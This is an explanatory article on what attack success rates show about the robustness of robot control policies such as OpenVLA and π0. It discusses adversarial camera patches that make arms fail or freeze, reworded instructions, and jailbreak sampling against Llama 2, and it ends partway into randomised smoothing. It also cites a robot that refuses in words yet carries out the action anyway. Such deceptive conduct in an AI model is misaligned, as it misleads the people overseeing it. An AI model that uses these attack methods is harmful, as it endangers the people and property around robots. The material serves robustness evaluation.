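# What a low attack success rate shows about a robot policy's robustness

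## Robot policies, attacks and the attack success rate

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's state and often a written instruction into movement commands. Researchers test a policy's robustness by attacking it, for example by putting a printed patch in front of the camera or rewording the instruction. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attack works. A high rate is fairly easy to interpret because it shows that somebody has found an attack that works, but a low rate could mean either that the policy withstood a good attack or that the attack was poor.

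### The closed loop

Many of the policies researchers now attack are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build one, developers take a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, and train it further to output robot movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a well-known example with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. The model's weights are public, which makes it convenient to test.

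A policy of this kind runs in a closed loop, in which it observes, acts and observes again. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. In a rollout where OpenVLA has to put a bowl on a plate, the policy first receives the instruction and a single picture from a fixed camera. It outputs seven numbers, of which three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and the last opens or closes it. The arm makes that one small movement. The camera then takes another picture, in which the gripper is slightly nearer the bowl, and the policy outputs seven more numbers. OpenVLA runs about six of these cycles a second on a single high-end desktop graphics card. Many cycles later, the gripper closes on the bowl, the arm lifts it and carries it over the plate, and the gripper opens.

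At each step, OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). One step can therefore affect the next only through the scene, by changing the positions of the arm and the bowl. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, how an error at one step alters the next observation and can build up over a long task.

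A policy's errors can also shrink during a task. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, argue that a policy trained only on clean demonstrations rarely encounters mistakes and so does not learn to recover from them, while more varied data gives it a range of corrections to use. If an attack nudges the gripper a centimetre to the left, the next image shows it there, and a policy with good corrections moves it back. A wrong action therefore may not make the task fail, and an evaluator has to run the whole loop of images and actions to find out whether it does.

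### Two ways of producing an action

A language model writes text by choosing tokens, one after another, from a fixed vocabulary. OpenVLA chooses robot movements in the same way. Its developers divided the range of each of the seven numbers in an action into 256 bins, and replaced the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary with these bins. The model outputs an action as seven tokens, which a decoder turns back into numbers. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the step between neighbouring bins at about 0.007, so an attack that pushes a token into the next bin changes the output but barely changes the arm's movement.

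π0, the model that Black and colleagues built at the company Physical Intelligence, works differently. Its input is two or three camera images, a command and the robot's joint angles. It starts from a block of random numbers the size of 50 future actions and refines the whole block in ten small steps, each of which brings it closer to movements that fit the images and the command. This is flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods that generate pictures. The result is a chunk of 50 actions at once, and since π0 can control robots at up to 50 actions a second, a full chunk may cover only a second of movement. The later model in *π0.5* (2025) belongs to the same family.

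When someone attacks π0, the same picture can produce a somewhat different movement each time because the model begins from fresh noise, whereas a token policy that always takes its most probable token repeats itself exactly. A token policy is also in effect a classifier, with a list of options and a probability for each, so an attacker can use methods that researchers developed against image classifiers. Flow matching has no such list, which may be why π0 or π0.5 is reported to have withstood an attack designed for OpenVLA.

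A model's name does not always show which family it belongs to. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists the usual choices as either discrete tokens or one of two continuous methods, diffusion and flow matching, but developers mix and swap the parts. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that replaces the token output with a small network that produces continuous numbers directly. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) places another popular policy, Octo, in both families. A claim that OpenVLA resisted an attack is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the variant.

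### LIBERO, the usual test bench

Real robots are slow and breakable, so much of the testing takes place in simulation. A common choice is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally designed to study robots that learn one task after another. *OpenVLA* and a later paper by Wang and colleagues use 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten.

| Suite | What differs between its ten tasks | OpenVLA's clean success rate |
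|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the right bowl stands, with an identical one nearby | 84.7% |
| Object | Which object the robot must pick up and place | 88.4% |
| Goal | What the robot must do with the same objects in the same layout | 79.2% |
| Long | Objects, layouts and goals together, in longer tasks | 53.7% |

The clean success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed without an attack. The figures come from *OpenVLA*, which fine-tuned a separate policy for each suite and ran 500 trials per suite with each of three random seeds. On the Long suite, nearly half the rollouts fail even without an attack.

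The simulation scores each rollout automatically against a set of goal conditions. For the task "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the conditions are that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. The rollout ends and counts as a success as soon as every condition holds. If time runs out first, it counts as a failure, even if some of the conditions hold. This task's goal has no conditions on what happens along the way, so a rollout in which the arm knocks a plate off the table before getting the bowl into the drawer still counts as a success.

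The evaluator chooses the time limit. Liu and colleagues allowed 600 steps in the original LIBERO experiments, while Wang and colleagues set each suite's limit to the maximum number of steps in its training data. A tighter limit turns some slow successes into failures, with or without an attack, so the clean and attacked rates need to be measured under the same limit. It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues' rates were. Their clean failure rates equal 100% minus the figures in the table, to the decimal, which suggests that they took the baseline from *OpenVLA* instead of rerunning it.

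### What an attacker may change

The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts 58 attack studies, collected up to August 2026, by the parts of the robot system they involve. Five of its categories cover most of what an attacker can do to a policy while it is running:

- The camera image. The attacker alters pixels, covers part of the picture with a patch, or interferes with the sensor itself, for instance with light. This category appears in 29 of the 58 studies.
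- Objects in the scene, such as a sign, label or screen with text on it. The camera captures the text correctly, and the system then treats it as an order (10 studies).
- The instruction, which the attacker rewords, extends or replaces (15 studies).
- The robot's state, meaning false joint angles, positions or feedback (4 studies).
- The action, where the attacker tampers with the commands on their way from the model to the motors, or aims directly at the model's action output (29 studies).

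These counts overlap because one study can carry several labels. A patch that enters through the camera to distort the movement often appears under both image and action, so the 29 in the last line overstates how many studies tamper with commands directly. A printed patch is a physical object in the scene, but the survey counts it as an attack through the camera because it works by corrupting the picture and contains no message for the robot to read. Liu and colleagues warn that the counts measure academic attention and are little evidence of which attacks are likely in practice. The survey also includes 16 studies of attacks on training data and model weights, which happen before the policy runs.

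An attack success rate has little meaning without a threat model, even if the type of attack is named. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants and knows, what they may change, and what resources they may use.

The attack method depends most on what the attacker knows about the policy. With white-box access, the attacker can see the policy's weights and compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push the output in a chosen direction. With black-box access, the attacker can only supply inputs and observe the outputs. The survey uses "gray-box" for cases in between, where the attacker knows the architecture or part of the robot's state. Real tests can also span these categories. In their simulation experiments, Wang and colleagues made their patches with full access to the OpenVLA policy for the Long suite, then tried the same patches on the policies for the other three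 suites. The test on the Long policy is white-box, while in the other three tests the attacker knows a policy closely related to the one under attack.

The perturbation budget limits what the attacker may change. For a patch, this is mostly its size. Wang and colleagues tried patches covering 3, 5, 7 and 10 per cent of the image (5 per cent is a square of about 50 by 50 pixels at OpenVLA's resolution), and the larger ones caused more failures. They also placed the patches where they hid neither the robot nor the objects. This restriction is sensible because a patch that blocks the view of the bowl would reveal little about the policy. The attacker's resources include computing time, the number of queries to the policy and, for a physical attack, the effort of getting near the robot. A success rate of 0% for a black-box attacker with a small patch and a few hundred queries doesn't show how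 the policy would perform against a large patch or a white-box attacker.

### Making the task fail, or making the robot obey

The goal of an untargeted attack is to make the task fail in any way. A targeted attack forces a behaviour that the attacker chose in advance, such as picking up the wrong object or no longer moving along one axis.

Wang and colleagues' strongest untargeted patch raised the failure rate to 100% on all four LIBERO suites, from an average of 23.5% with no patch. For comparison, they also tested patches of unoptimised random noise, which gave a failure rate of 28.3%. Some failures in attacked rollouts would therefore have happened anyway, or with any clutter in the picture.

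For the targeted attack, Wang and colleagues tried to hold one of the seven movement numbers at zero. On average, 99.5% of rollouts failed when the target was the shift along the x-axis, and 67.6% failed when it was the rotation about that axis. They explain the lower rate by saying that the tasks can often be completed without that rotation. But task failure is an odd measure of a targeted attack. If the patch holds the rotation at zero as intended and the bowl still reaches the plate, the attack has achieved its aim but is counted as unsuccessful.

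Conversely, a policy can have a very low targeted attack success rate even though an attacker can make it fail whenever they like. If an attack makes an arm thrash about and drop the bowl, it counts as a success for an untargeted attacker but a failure for one who wanted the bowl delivered to a particular spot.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the evaluator judges that the attacker's goal was met. Two evaluators can get different rates from the same recordings if they define "case" or "goal" differently.

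Suppose an evaluator attacks a policy in 100 rollouts and reports 0 successes. The policy may be robust, but it is also possible that the patch was too small, that the attack suited another kind of model, that hardly any attack could have reached the goal, or that some attacks would have succeeded in the next 100 rollouts.

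## What counts as a successful attack, and out of how many

After running 100 attacked rollouts, an evaluator still has to decide which ones count as successes for the attacker and what to divide by. There are at least four ways to do this, and they can give very different attack success rates for a policy that often fails even without an attack.

### Four ways to compute the rate

The simplest definition of attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked rollouts that fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR this way in its tests of DURA, an attack that uses an image generator to make patches look like ordinary pictures. This definition counts every failure as a successful attack, including failures that would have happened anyway.

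Relative ASR tries to correct for that. The evaluator subtracts the attacked success rate from the clean success rate, then divides the difference by the clean success rate. Here are both calculations for two invented policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without attack | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Successes under attack | 90 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Failure rate under attack | 10% | 43% |
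| Relative ASR | 5.3% | 5% |

Policy B looks more than four times as vulnerable as policy A by failure rate, but very slightly less vulnerable by relative ASR. Policy B fails 40 times in 100 without any attack, so the attack does not cause most of its 43% failure rate.

Relative ASR is calculated from only the two success totals, so a value of 5% does not necessarily mean that the attack broke 5% of the tasks that used to work. Tasks that the attack broke cancel against tasks that failed in the clean run but succeeded in the attacked one. Such rescues can occur by luck, for instance when a policy starts from different random noise or when a patch nudges the arm in a helpful direction. If the evaluator ran the same 100 starting states both times, the attack broke between 5 and 10 of policy A's working tasks and between 3 and 43 of policy B's. If rescues outnumber breakages, relative ASR is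 negative. For example, a policy that goes from 57 successes to 60 under attack scores −5.3%. Some published results include negative values, such as those for a method called DRIFT.

The third calculation avoids the cancelling. The evaluator first runs every starting state without an attack, then attacks only those that succeeded. Liu and colleagues recommend testing every type of attack on this same subset. The result is the fraction of those successes that the attack turns into failures, so it always falls between 0 and 100%. For policy B, it would show whether the attack broke 3 of the 60 working tasks or 43.

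If a policy behaves randomly, some of its failures under attack would have happened anyway. Suppose it has a 60% chance of success from every starting state, and the evaluator keeps only the states where it succeeded on a clean run. On a second clean run, it would fail from about 40% of them. The evaluator would count these failures as successful attacks unless they repeated the clean run on those states.

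Targeted ASR, the fourth option, counts only the cases where the attacker's chosen outcome occurs. DURA's patches, like Wang and colleagues' targeted ones, are meant to force a particular action, such as holding the arm still, but the ASR counts any failed task. Han and colleagues therefore also report attack precision, which is the share of steps in each rollout where the action matches the target, averaged over all rollouts. For OpenVLA, this was 82.0% with white-box access and 67.3% with black-box access. It was 25.0% with no patch, so an attack with a precision of 25% would have achieved nothing.

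### How often the policy fails without the attack

Han and colleagues also ran OpenVLA with an ordinary patch that had not been optimised to make the policy fail. The table gives their ASR, the percentage of failed rollouts, on the four LIBERO suites. TMA-NES is an existing attack that they adapted to need only the policy's action outputs, and the attack in the DURA row is also limited to those outputs.

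| What the camera sees | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Ordinary patch | 27.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 39.5 |
| TMA-NES patch | 43.0 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 42.3 |
| DURA patch | 100.0 | 96.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 |

OpenVLA has an "attack success rate" of 23.5% with no attack and 39.5% with a harmless patch in view. TMA-NES averages 42.3%, only 2.8 points above the harmless patch, and does worse than that patch on the Object and Long suites. DURA reaches 80% on the Long suite, but that is only 13 points above the harmless patch on the same suite.

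A run with no patch shows how often the policy fails without an attack. A run with an unoptimised patch also captures the effect of having something unfamiliar in view, which may cover part of the scene or make the image less like the training data. Wang and colleagues used random noise as the unoptimised patch, but Han and colleagues' ordinary picture is a better match for DURA, whose patches also look natural. Any increase in the failure rate over an unoptimised patch of the same size, position and general appearance comes from the optimisation.

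Han and colleagues probably copied the no-patch row from OpenVLA's published results, a weakness it shares with the baseline in Wang and colleagues' paper. Part of the 16-point gap between no patch and an ordinary patch might therefore reflect a difference in the test set-up. The comparison between the ordinary patch and the attacks looks more reliable. For attack precision, Han and colleagues report only the no-patch control, which can't establish their claim that the optimised patch caused the freezing and that inserting just any patch would not have been enough.

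We learn little about a policy's robustness from an attack that does no better than an ordinary patch. Han and colleagues also tested π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs tokens. It failed in 14.5% of rollouts with no patch, 20.8% with an ordinary patch, 26.0% under UPA-RFAS (an attack designed to transfer between models) and 100% under DURA. Without the DURA result, a reader could reasonably think that π0-FAST resists patches fairly well.

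Subtracting the control also leaves out failures that the robot's owner probably cares about. If OpenVLA fails 39.5% of the time with a harmless picture in view, that is a problem for the owner whether or not an attacker can raise that rate.

### Successes at different stages

In many robots, a language model makes a plan and separate software carries it out. Liu and colleagues distinguish four stages at which an attack on such a system can succeed: the system accepts the malicious intent, its plan changes, it issues an executable action, and the action has a physical consequence. They define a planning-layer attack success rate (ASR), the share of tasks where the plan satisfies the attacker's goal, and an execution-layer ASR, the share where the final state of the world satisfies it.

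Suppose an attacker tries to make a robot drop a glass in each of 100 tasks. In 60 of them, the planner writes a plan that includes dropping the glass, but the gripper is too wide to pick it up. The planning-layer ASR is 60% and the execution-layer ASR is 0%. If the evaluator reports only the 0%, a reader might conclude that the planner resisted the attack, even though the robot could carry out those 60 plans if its owner fitted a smaller gripper.

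A zero success rate at an early stage can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study, *BadRobot*, that found a mismatch between refusing in words and acting safely. If a robot answers "I can't do that" and does it anyway, an evaluator who scores only the text would record a refusal.

Liu and colleagues suggest dividing execution-layer ASR by planning-layer ASR as a coarse measure of how often a changed plan leads to a physical result. One problem is that the two rates may count successes in different tasks. If 10 plans change and 10 glasses fall, the ratio is 1, even if the robot knocked over all 10 glasses by accident in tasks where the plan hadn't changed. Evaluators need to keep the results for each task to tell whether the glasses fell in the tasks where the plan changed.

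This division into stages also doesn't fit every system. OpenVLA goes from image and instruction to movement without writing a plan to check, so a claim that an attack "had no effect on planning" would be hard to test. The evaluator can still compare the actions with the physical outcomes.

### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put these problems into a general framework. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests, but most of the argument carries over to robots. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, and say that four choices define this probability:

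- the goals, meaning which harmful outcomes the attacker tries for and how often each one comes up;
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources;
- the criterion for success, which a judge (a person or a program) applies in practice;
- the aggregation, meaning how the results of several attempts at one goal become a single result.

If two studies differ on any of these, their ASRs may estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. Recruiting more patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Similarly, "OpenVLA has an ASR of 3%" doesn't specify what was measured. It would be much closer to a full specification to say that a 5% patch, optimised with white-box access, makes OpenVLA fail in 3%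 of single attempts at tasks from the Object suite.

A poorly chosen set of goals can easily distort the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. They judged that complying with the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly be fine in two. Harmless goals inflate the ASR because the model has no reason to refuse them. A robot study can have the opposite problem if it includes goals that the robot could not reach under any circumstances, since these lower the ASR.

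Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these demands to all adversarial testing. A tester who only wants to show that a dangerous behaviour is possible needs just one clear example, without an agreed denominator.

### Mistakes by the judge

Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, and assuming that these error rates are the same in every case, Chouldechova and colleagues give:

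expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Suppose that α is 1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 5%. The expected ASR is then 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85%, nearly six times the true value. The judge labels about 95% of attacks correctly, but most of the attacks it labels as successful actually failed. When real successes are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false positives than there are real successes.

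Misses matter more for interpreting a low rate. Suppose a judge never gives a false positive but catches only one in five real successes. If α is 10%, the expected ASR is 2%. This judge is right 92% of the time, and in a test of 100 independent rollouts it has a 13% chance of reporting no successes.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

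With the numbers from the first example, this turns 5.85% back into 1%. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a sample of cases checked by hand. The sample needs plenty of cases that the judge judged unsuccessful, because these include any successes it missed and make up nearly all the cases when the reported rate is low. The error rates may also vary between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%.

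Some robot tests are easy to score reliably. LIBERO's automatic scoring should rarely be wrong about whether the bowl is on the plate. Errors are more likely when a person or a vision model judges from a video whether the arm came dangerously close to someone's hand.

### One attempt or the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% on a version of the language model Llama 2, while a rival called GCG had 31%. The experimenters had sampled 392 responses to each prompt for Generation Exploitation and kept the one that looked most successful, but had sampled only one response to each prompt for GCG.

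If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.01 and k = 392, this is 98%. The same attack on the same system has an ASR of 1% if the evaluator counts single attempts and 98% if they count goals the attacker eventually reaches.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of the published difference came from repetition. With two sizes of Llama 2 and 100 prompts, the single-attempt ASR stayed around 20% under most sampling settings, while the best-of-49 ASR rose as sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and 49 attempts are enough to exploit a small chance. They also sent the smaller model the unaltered harmful prompt 50 times with very random sampling, which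 worked for 83% of prompts. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, although with a slightly different judge.

Which attack success rate matters depends on how many chances the attacker gets. A patch stuck to a workbench can cause a failure each time the robot does a task there, even when the attacker isn't present. A 1% rate per rollout could then mean a failure every few hours on a busy production line. If the attacker has to sneak into the building for every attempt, the single-attempt rate is more relevant.

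The formula also assumes that every case has the same p, and you can't check this from an average. An ASR of 1% could mean that the attack has a 1% chance in every situation, so at least one of 392 attempts will almost always succeed. Or it could mean that the attack always works in one situation out of 100 and never in the rest, so repeating it in each situation leaves the ASR at 1%. To distinguish these, the evaluator has to run the same cases more than once. This is easy for a policy like π0, whose movements vary from run to run, but for a policy that always takes its most probable token, the evaluator has to change the starting position or the patch each time.

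Repeating an attack also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of counting each failed attempt as a success, a best-of-392 test will yield an ASR of about 98% for an attack that never works.

### Policies that could not have obeyed

The low rates so far in this section come from how evaluators count. Even when the counting is sound, a rate can be low because the policy lacks an ability that the attack depends on.

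The clearest example concerns language. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of ordinary change, including camera position, lighting and wording, none of them optimised by an attacker. Moving the camera lowered the policies' success rate by about 62 percentage points on average. Rewording the instruction lowered it by 25.3 points, the second-smallest drop. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, a relative ASR of 16% if we treat the rewording as an attack.

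Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the policies might understand language well, pick out a few keywords, or mostly disregard the instruction. The keyword explanation seemed unlikely because some of the new instructions replaced object names with descriptions, such as calling a plate a flat surface for holding food. To test whether the instruction mattered at all, they gave the policies a blank one. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and its performance fell substantially only on the Long suite.

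Fei and colleagues then changed what the instruction asked for. If the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup, the new one was to pick up the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero. The recordings show that in nearly all the cases they examined, the robot carried on with the original task, for example picking up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter. This suggests that the policies were failing to follow the new instruction, rather than understanding it but being bad at grasping the new object.

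Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters, the arm moved almost exactly as before and reached for the salad dressing. It made the same grasping motion when they removed the bottle from the scene. They call the apparent stability of these policies illusory. The evidence consists of example rollouts, without rates, and seems somewhat at odds with their introduction, which also describes the policies as very sensitive to paraphrase.

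The original OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, a relative ASR of 65%. By this measure OpenVLA-OFT looks far more robust, but at least on the Object suite its success rate held steady because it hardly used the instruction. Changing the instruction has little effect on such a policy, even when the change comes from an owner who wants a different object.

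The choice of tasks can produce the same illusion. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests π0, with an added steering method, by replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The policy still succeeded in 96.2% of rollouts on the Object suite, but in only 5.4% on the Goal suite. The ten Goal tasks share the same objects and layout, so the image doesn't reveal which task the robot should do, while in the Object suite it apparently does. An evaluator who tested altered instructions only on the Object suite would get a very low ASR from almost any attack that doesn't change the image.

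This problem probably extends beyond LIBERO. According to *LangGap* (2026), three other popular simulated benchmarks, RLBench, Meta-World and CALVIN, also don't force a policy to rely on language. *LangGap* cites an audit of VLA training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique, so training may have done little to teach the policies to read them carefully.

More recent policies get better scores on reworded instructions, but the scores alone don't show whether the policies understand the instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one policy succeeded on 1,289 of the 1,537 language variants in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, or 83.9%, and cautions that this doesn't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations. The denominator is also filtered for difficulty. Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of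 their baseline models could solve, which left 10,030 after some balancing. Failure rates on the benchmark are therefore likely to be higher than on the original mix.

An evaluator can test whether a policy ignores its instructions by changing an instruction's meaning and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes. A policy that understands language should act the same when only the wording changes and differently when the meaning changes. If it acts the same in both cases, its low ASR under altered wording is no evidence of robustness. The evaluator should score what the robot does, because task success alone can't distinguish a policy that ignored the new instruction from one that tried to follow it and failed.

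Rewording also has little effect in some systems that do use the instruction. In the design described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a high-level planner interprets the instruction, and rephrasings never reach the part that produces the movements. A low ASR for the movement part doesn't show what an attacker could do to the planner.

Similar reasoning applies to cameras. Fei and colleagues found that several policies coped well with changes in lighting, and suspected that a second camera on the robot's wrist was helping. When they blacked out only the main camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of rollouts. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero. Because these policies can partly manage without the main camera, a patch that only the main camera can see might have a low ASR. That wouldn't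 show that the policies would resist a patch the wrist camera can see.

A policy's physical skill also limits the ASR. If a policy can't pour water when its owner asks, an attacker won't get it to pour water over a laptop. Suppose a targeted attack has an ASR of 8%, and the policy manages the same action in only 10% of rollouts when the evaluator openly asks for it. The attack already succeeds almost as often as the policy's skill allows, and the ASR may well rise when a more capable version comes out. In the extreme case, as Liu and colleagues note, a defence that makes the robot refuse every task would have an ASR near zero and be of little use.

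For this reason evaluators should report clean performance next to the ASR. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a similar pair of figures for AI agents that work on computers, which they attack by planting malicious material in the files the agents use. Two of the systems they tested had the same ASR, 33.5%, but one completed 37.4% of its ordinary tasks under attack and the other 17.4%. They warn that a lower ASR may sometimes go with weaker or more cautious execution. For a robot, the most direct check is to ask the policy for the attacker's target behaviour, or a harmless stand-in, with no attack present. If the policy can't do it even then, its ASR will be 0% whether or not it is robust.

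## Why attacks give a lower bound and certificates an upper bound

Even if an evaluator has counted the successes correctly and the policy is capable of what the attacker wants, the attack success rate (ASR) describes only the attack the evaluator tried. The robot's owner would rather know how often the strongest possible attack would succeed, because a real attacker can keep looking for a better one. The ASR of any attack is a lower bound on that figure. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

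### What the strongest attack would achieve

Let x be a scenario, such as a task with a particular instruction and starting layout, and let δ be an attack. The threat model permits a set of attacks Δ(x) in that scenario. Write p(x, δ) for the probability that attack δ succeeds in scenario x. Even a fixed patch may only succeed some of the time, since a policy like π0 starts from fresh noise on every run. The policy's susceptibility is:

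S = average over x of [ sup of p(x, δ) over all δ in Δ(x) ]

"Sup" is short for supremum, the highest value that p reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. If there are three equally common scenarios, and the best permitted attacks on them succeed with probabilities of 100%, 20% and 0%, the susceptibility is 40%.

This adapts a definition for classifiers from *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018). Their definition is the worst loss an attacker can cause by changing an image within a small distance, averaged over images. For a robot, if the threat model lets the attacker watch the arm, δ can also be a rule that chooses each change based on what the arm has done so far.

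Nobody can calculate S for a real policy by trying every possible attack. A 50-by-50-pixel colour patch, for example, has 7,500 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible patches has about 18,000 digits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an evaluator can estimate average performance by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand cases, but not worst-case performance. A random sample of patches is very unlikely to include the most damaging one.

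### Why any attack gives a lower bound

Suppose an attack method A picks a permitted attack A(x) for each scenario. Then:

p(x, A(x)) ≤ sup of p(x, δ), for every x

average over x of p(x, A(x)) ≤ S

The left side of the second line is the method's true ASR. The argument doesn't depend on how the method works, so even a random sticker on the table gives a valid lower bound, though probably a very low one.

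Trying more attacks can raise the best true rate found but never lower it. An evaluator can also choose the best attack separately for each scenario. The resulting average is at least as high as the rate of the best single attack, and it still can't exceed S.

The same reasoning applies to a universal patch, which is a single image that the attacker uses unchanged across tasks and rollouts. Suppose one patch always makes the arm miss when the bowl is on the left and never when it is on the right, while another patch does the reverse. If the two layouts are equally common, each patch has an ASR of 50% when used everywhere, but an attacker who fits the patch to the layout reaches 100%. In general, the bound from the best universal patch is no higher than the bound from patches fitted to each scenario. If the threat model limits the attacker to one printed patch that must stay in place, the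 50% is the relevant figure, and S should be defined using the best single patch across all scenarios.

A measured rate can be far from the true worst case. Uesato and colleagues retested several published defences for image classifiers with stronger attacks, under the same limits on how much each pixel could change. Accuracy fell from 75% in the original test to 0% for a denoiser, and from 75% to below 10% for PixelDefend. For adversarial training, they report only that the true accuracy is below the original 47%.

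Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its true worst-case error rate and the rate the attack measures. The exact gap is unknown, but a second attack gives a minimum. For the denoiser, the second attack cut accuracy from 75% to 0%, so the original test had understated its error rate by at least 75 percentage points.

When the measured ASR is zero, the inequality becomes S ≥ 0, which is true without any experiment. Any stronger conclusion from the zero must rest on a judgement about how good the attack was.

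### When the bound fails

The inequality applies to the true success rates of permitted attacks, which an evaluator's reported ASR may not match. If the judge counts failed attacks as successes, the reported ASR can exceed S. Missed successes lower the reported ASR, which weakens the bound but leaves it valid.

If any failed task counts as a success for the attacker, both p(x, δ) and S include failures that would have happened without an attack. OpenVLA's 39.5% failure rate with a harmless picture in view is therefore a valid lower bound on how often it would fail under the strongest patch, but not on how many failures an attack adds.

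An attack outside the threat model doesn't give a bound for that threat model. If the limit is 5% of the image, a patch that covers 7% may succeed more often than any permitted patch. Carlini and colleagues insist that people who try to break defences follow this rule. If a defence is claimed to resist changes up to a certain size on one measure, an attack that stays small only on another measure doesn't refute the claim, though it may be useful research.

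A sample rate can also be higher than the true rate. An attack with a true rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of succeeding in 3 or more of 100 independent rollouts. An evaluator who then reports that S is at least 3% may be wrong, and the risk grows if they test many attacks and report the highest result. A sample rate of 0% can't exceed S, since S can't be negative.

### Random disturbances are a different test

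Some robustness tests measure how a policy copes with random disturbances. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines robustness as an average over a set of disturbances. Such an average can look excellent even if the policy fails completely in the worst case.

Suppose only two stickers can appear on the robot's table. The green one has no effect, while the red one makes the arm drop the bowl every time. If the red sticker appears by chance in one of every 1,000 rollouts, the robot fails in 0.1% of rollouts. An attacker would use the red sticker every time, so the susceptibility is 100%.

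Random testing can easily miss the red sticker. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random cases, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. But if the strongest attacker can't cause a failure, random disturbances from the same set can't either.

The word "certificate" can hide this difference. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a buyer to test a control policy without seeing inside it. The test runs 10,000 episodes at each noise setting and counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. It then calculates an upper bound on the true failure rate at 90% confidence, adjusted for the number of settings, and certifies the policy at each setting where the bound is at most 5%.

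In one simulated task, a policy trained with a safety constraint failed in 2.87% of episodes without noise, with an upper bound of 3.28%. With random noise of nominal strength 0.10 on its actions, the bound rose only slightly, to 3.37%. Adding noise of the same nominal strength to the observations as well raised the failure rate to 68.15% with Gaussian noise (drawn from a bell curve) and 48.30% with uniform noise. The result depended heavily on the evaluator's choice even between two kinds of random noise.

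These are upper bounds on the failure rate under one specified source of noise. We can infer very little about S from them, because S could be 100% for a policy that passes. GS and colleagues state that smoothing methods certify policies against attacks, while their own work addresses natural noise. But they also run a test with bounded "adversarial" disturbances and report certificates for it. Those bounds cover only the disturbances that the test generated. Other disturbances within the same limits might cause many more failures.

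### How randomised smoothing works

A certificate against attacks must put an upper bound on p(x, δ) for every permitted δ. Suppose a proof shows that, in 70% of scenarios, no permitted attack can succeed. Then S is at most 30%, even if attacks always succeed in the rest. If the best attack tried has a true ASR of 12%, S lies between 12% and 30%, provided both figures are for the same policy and threat model.

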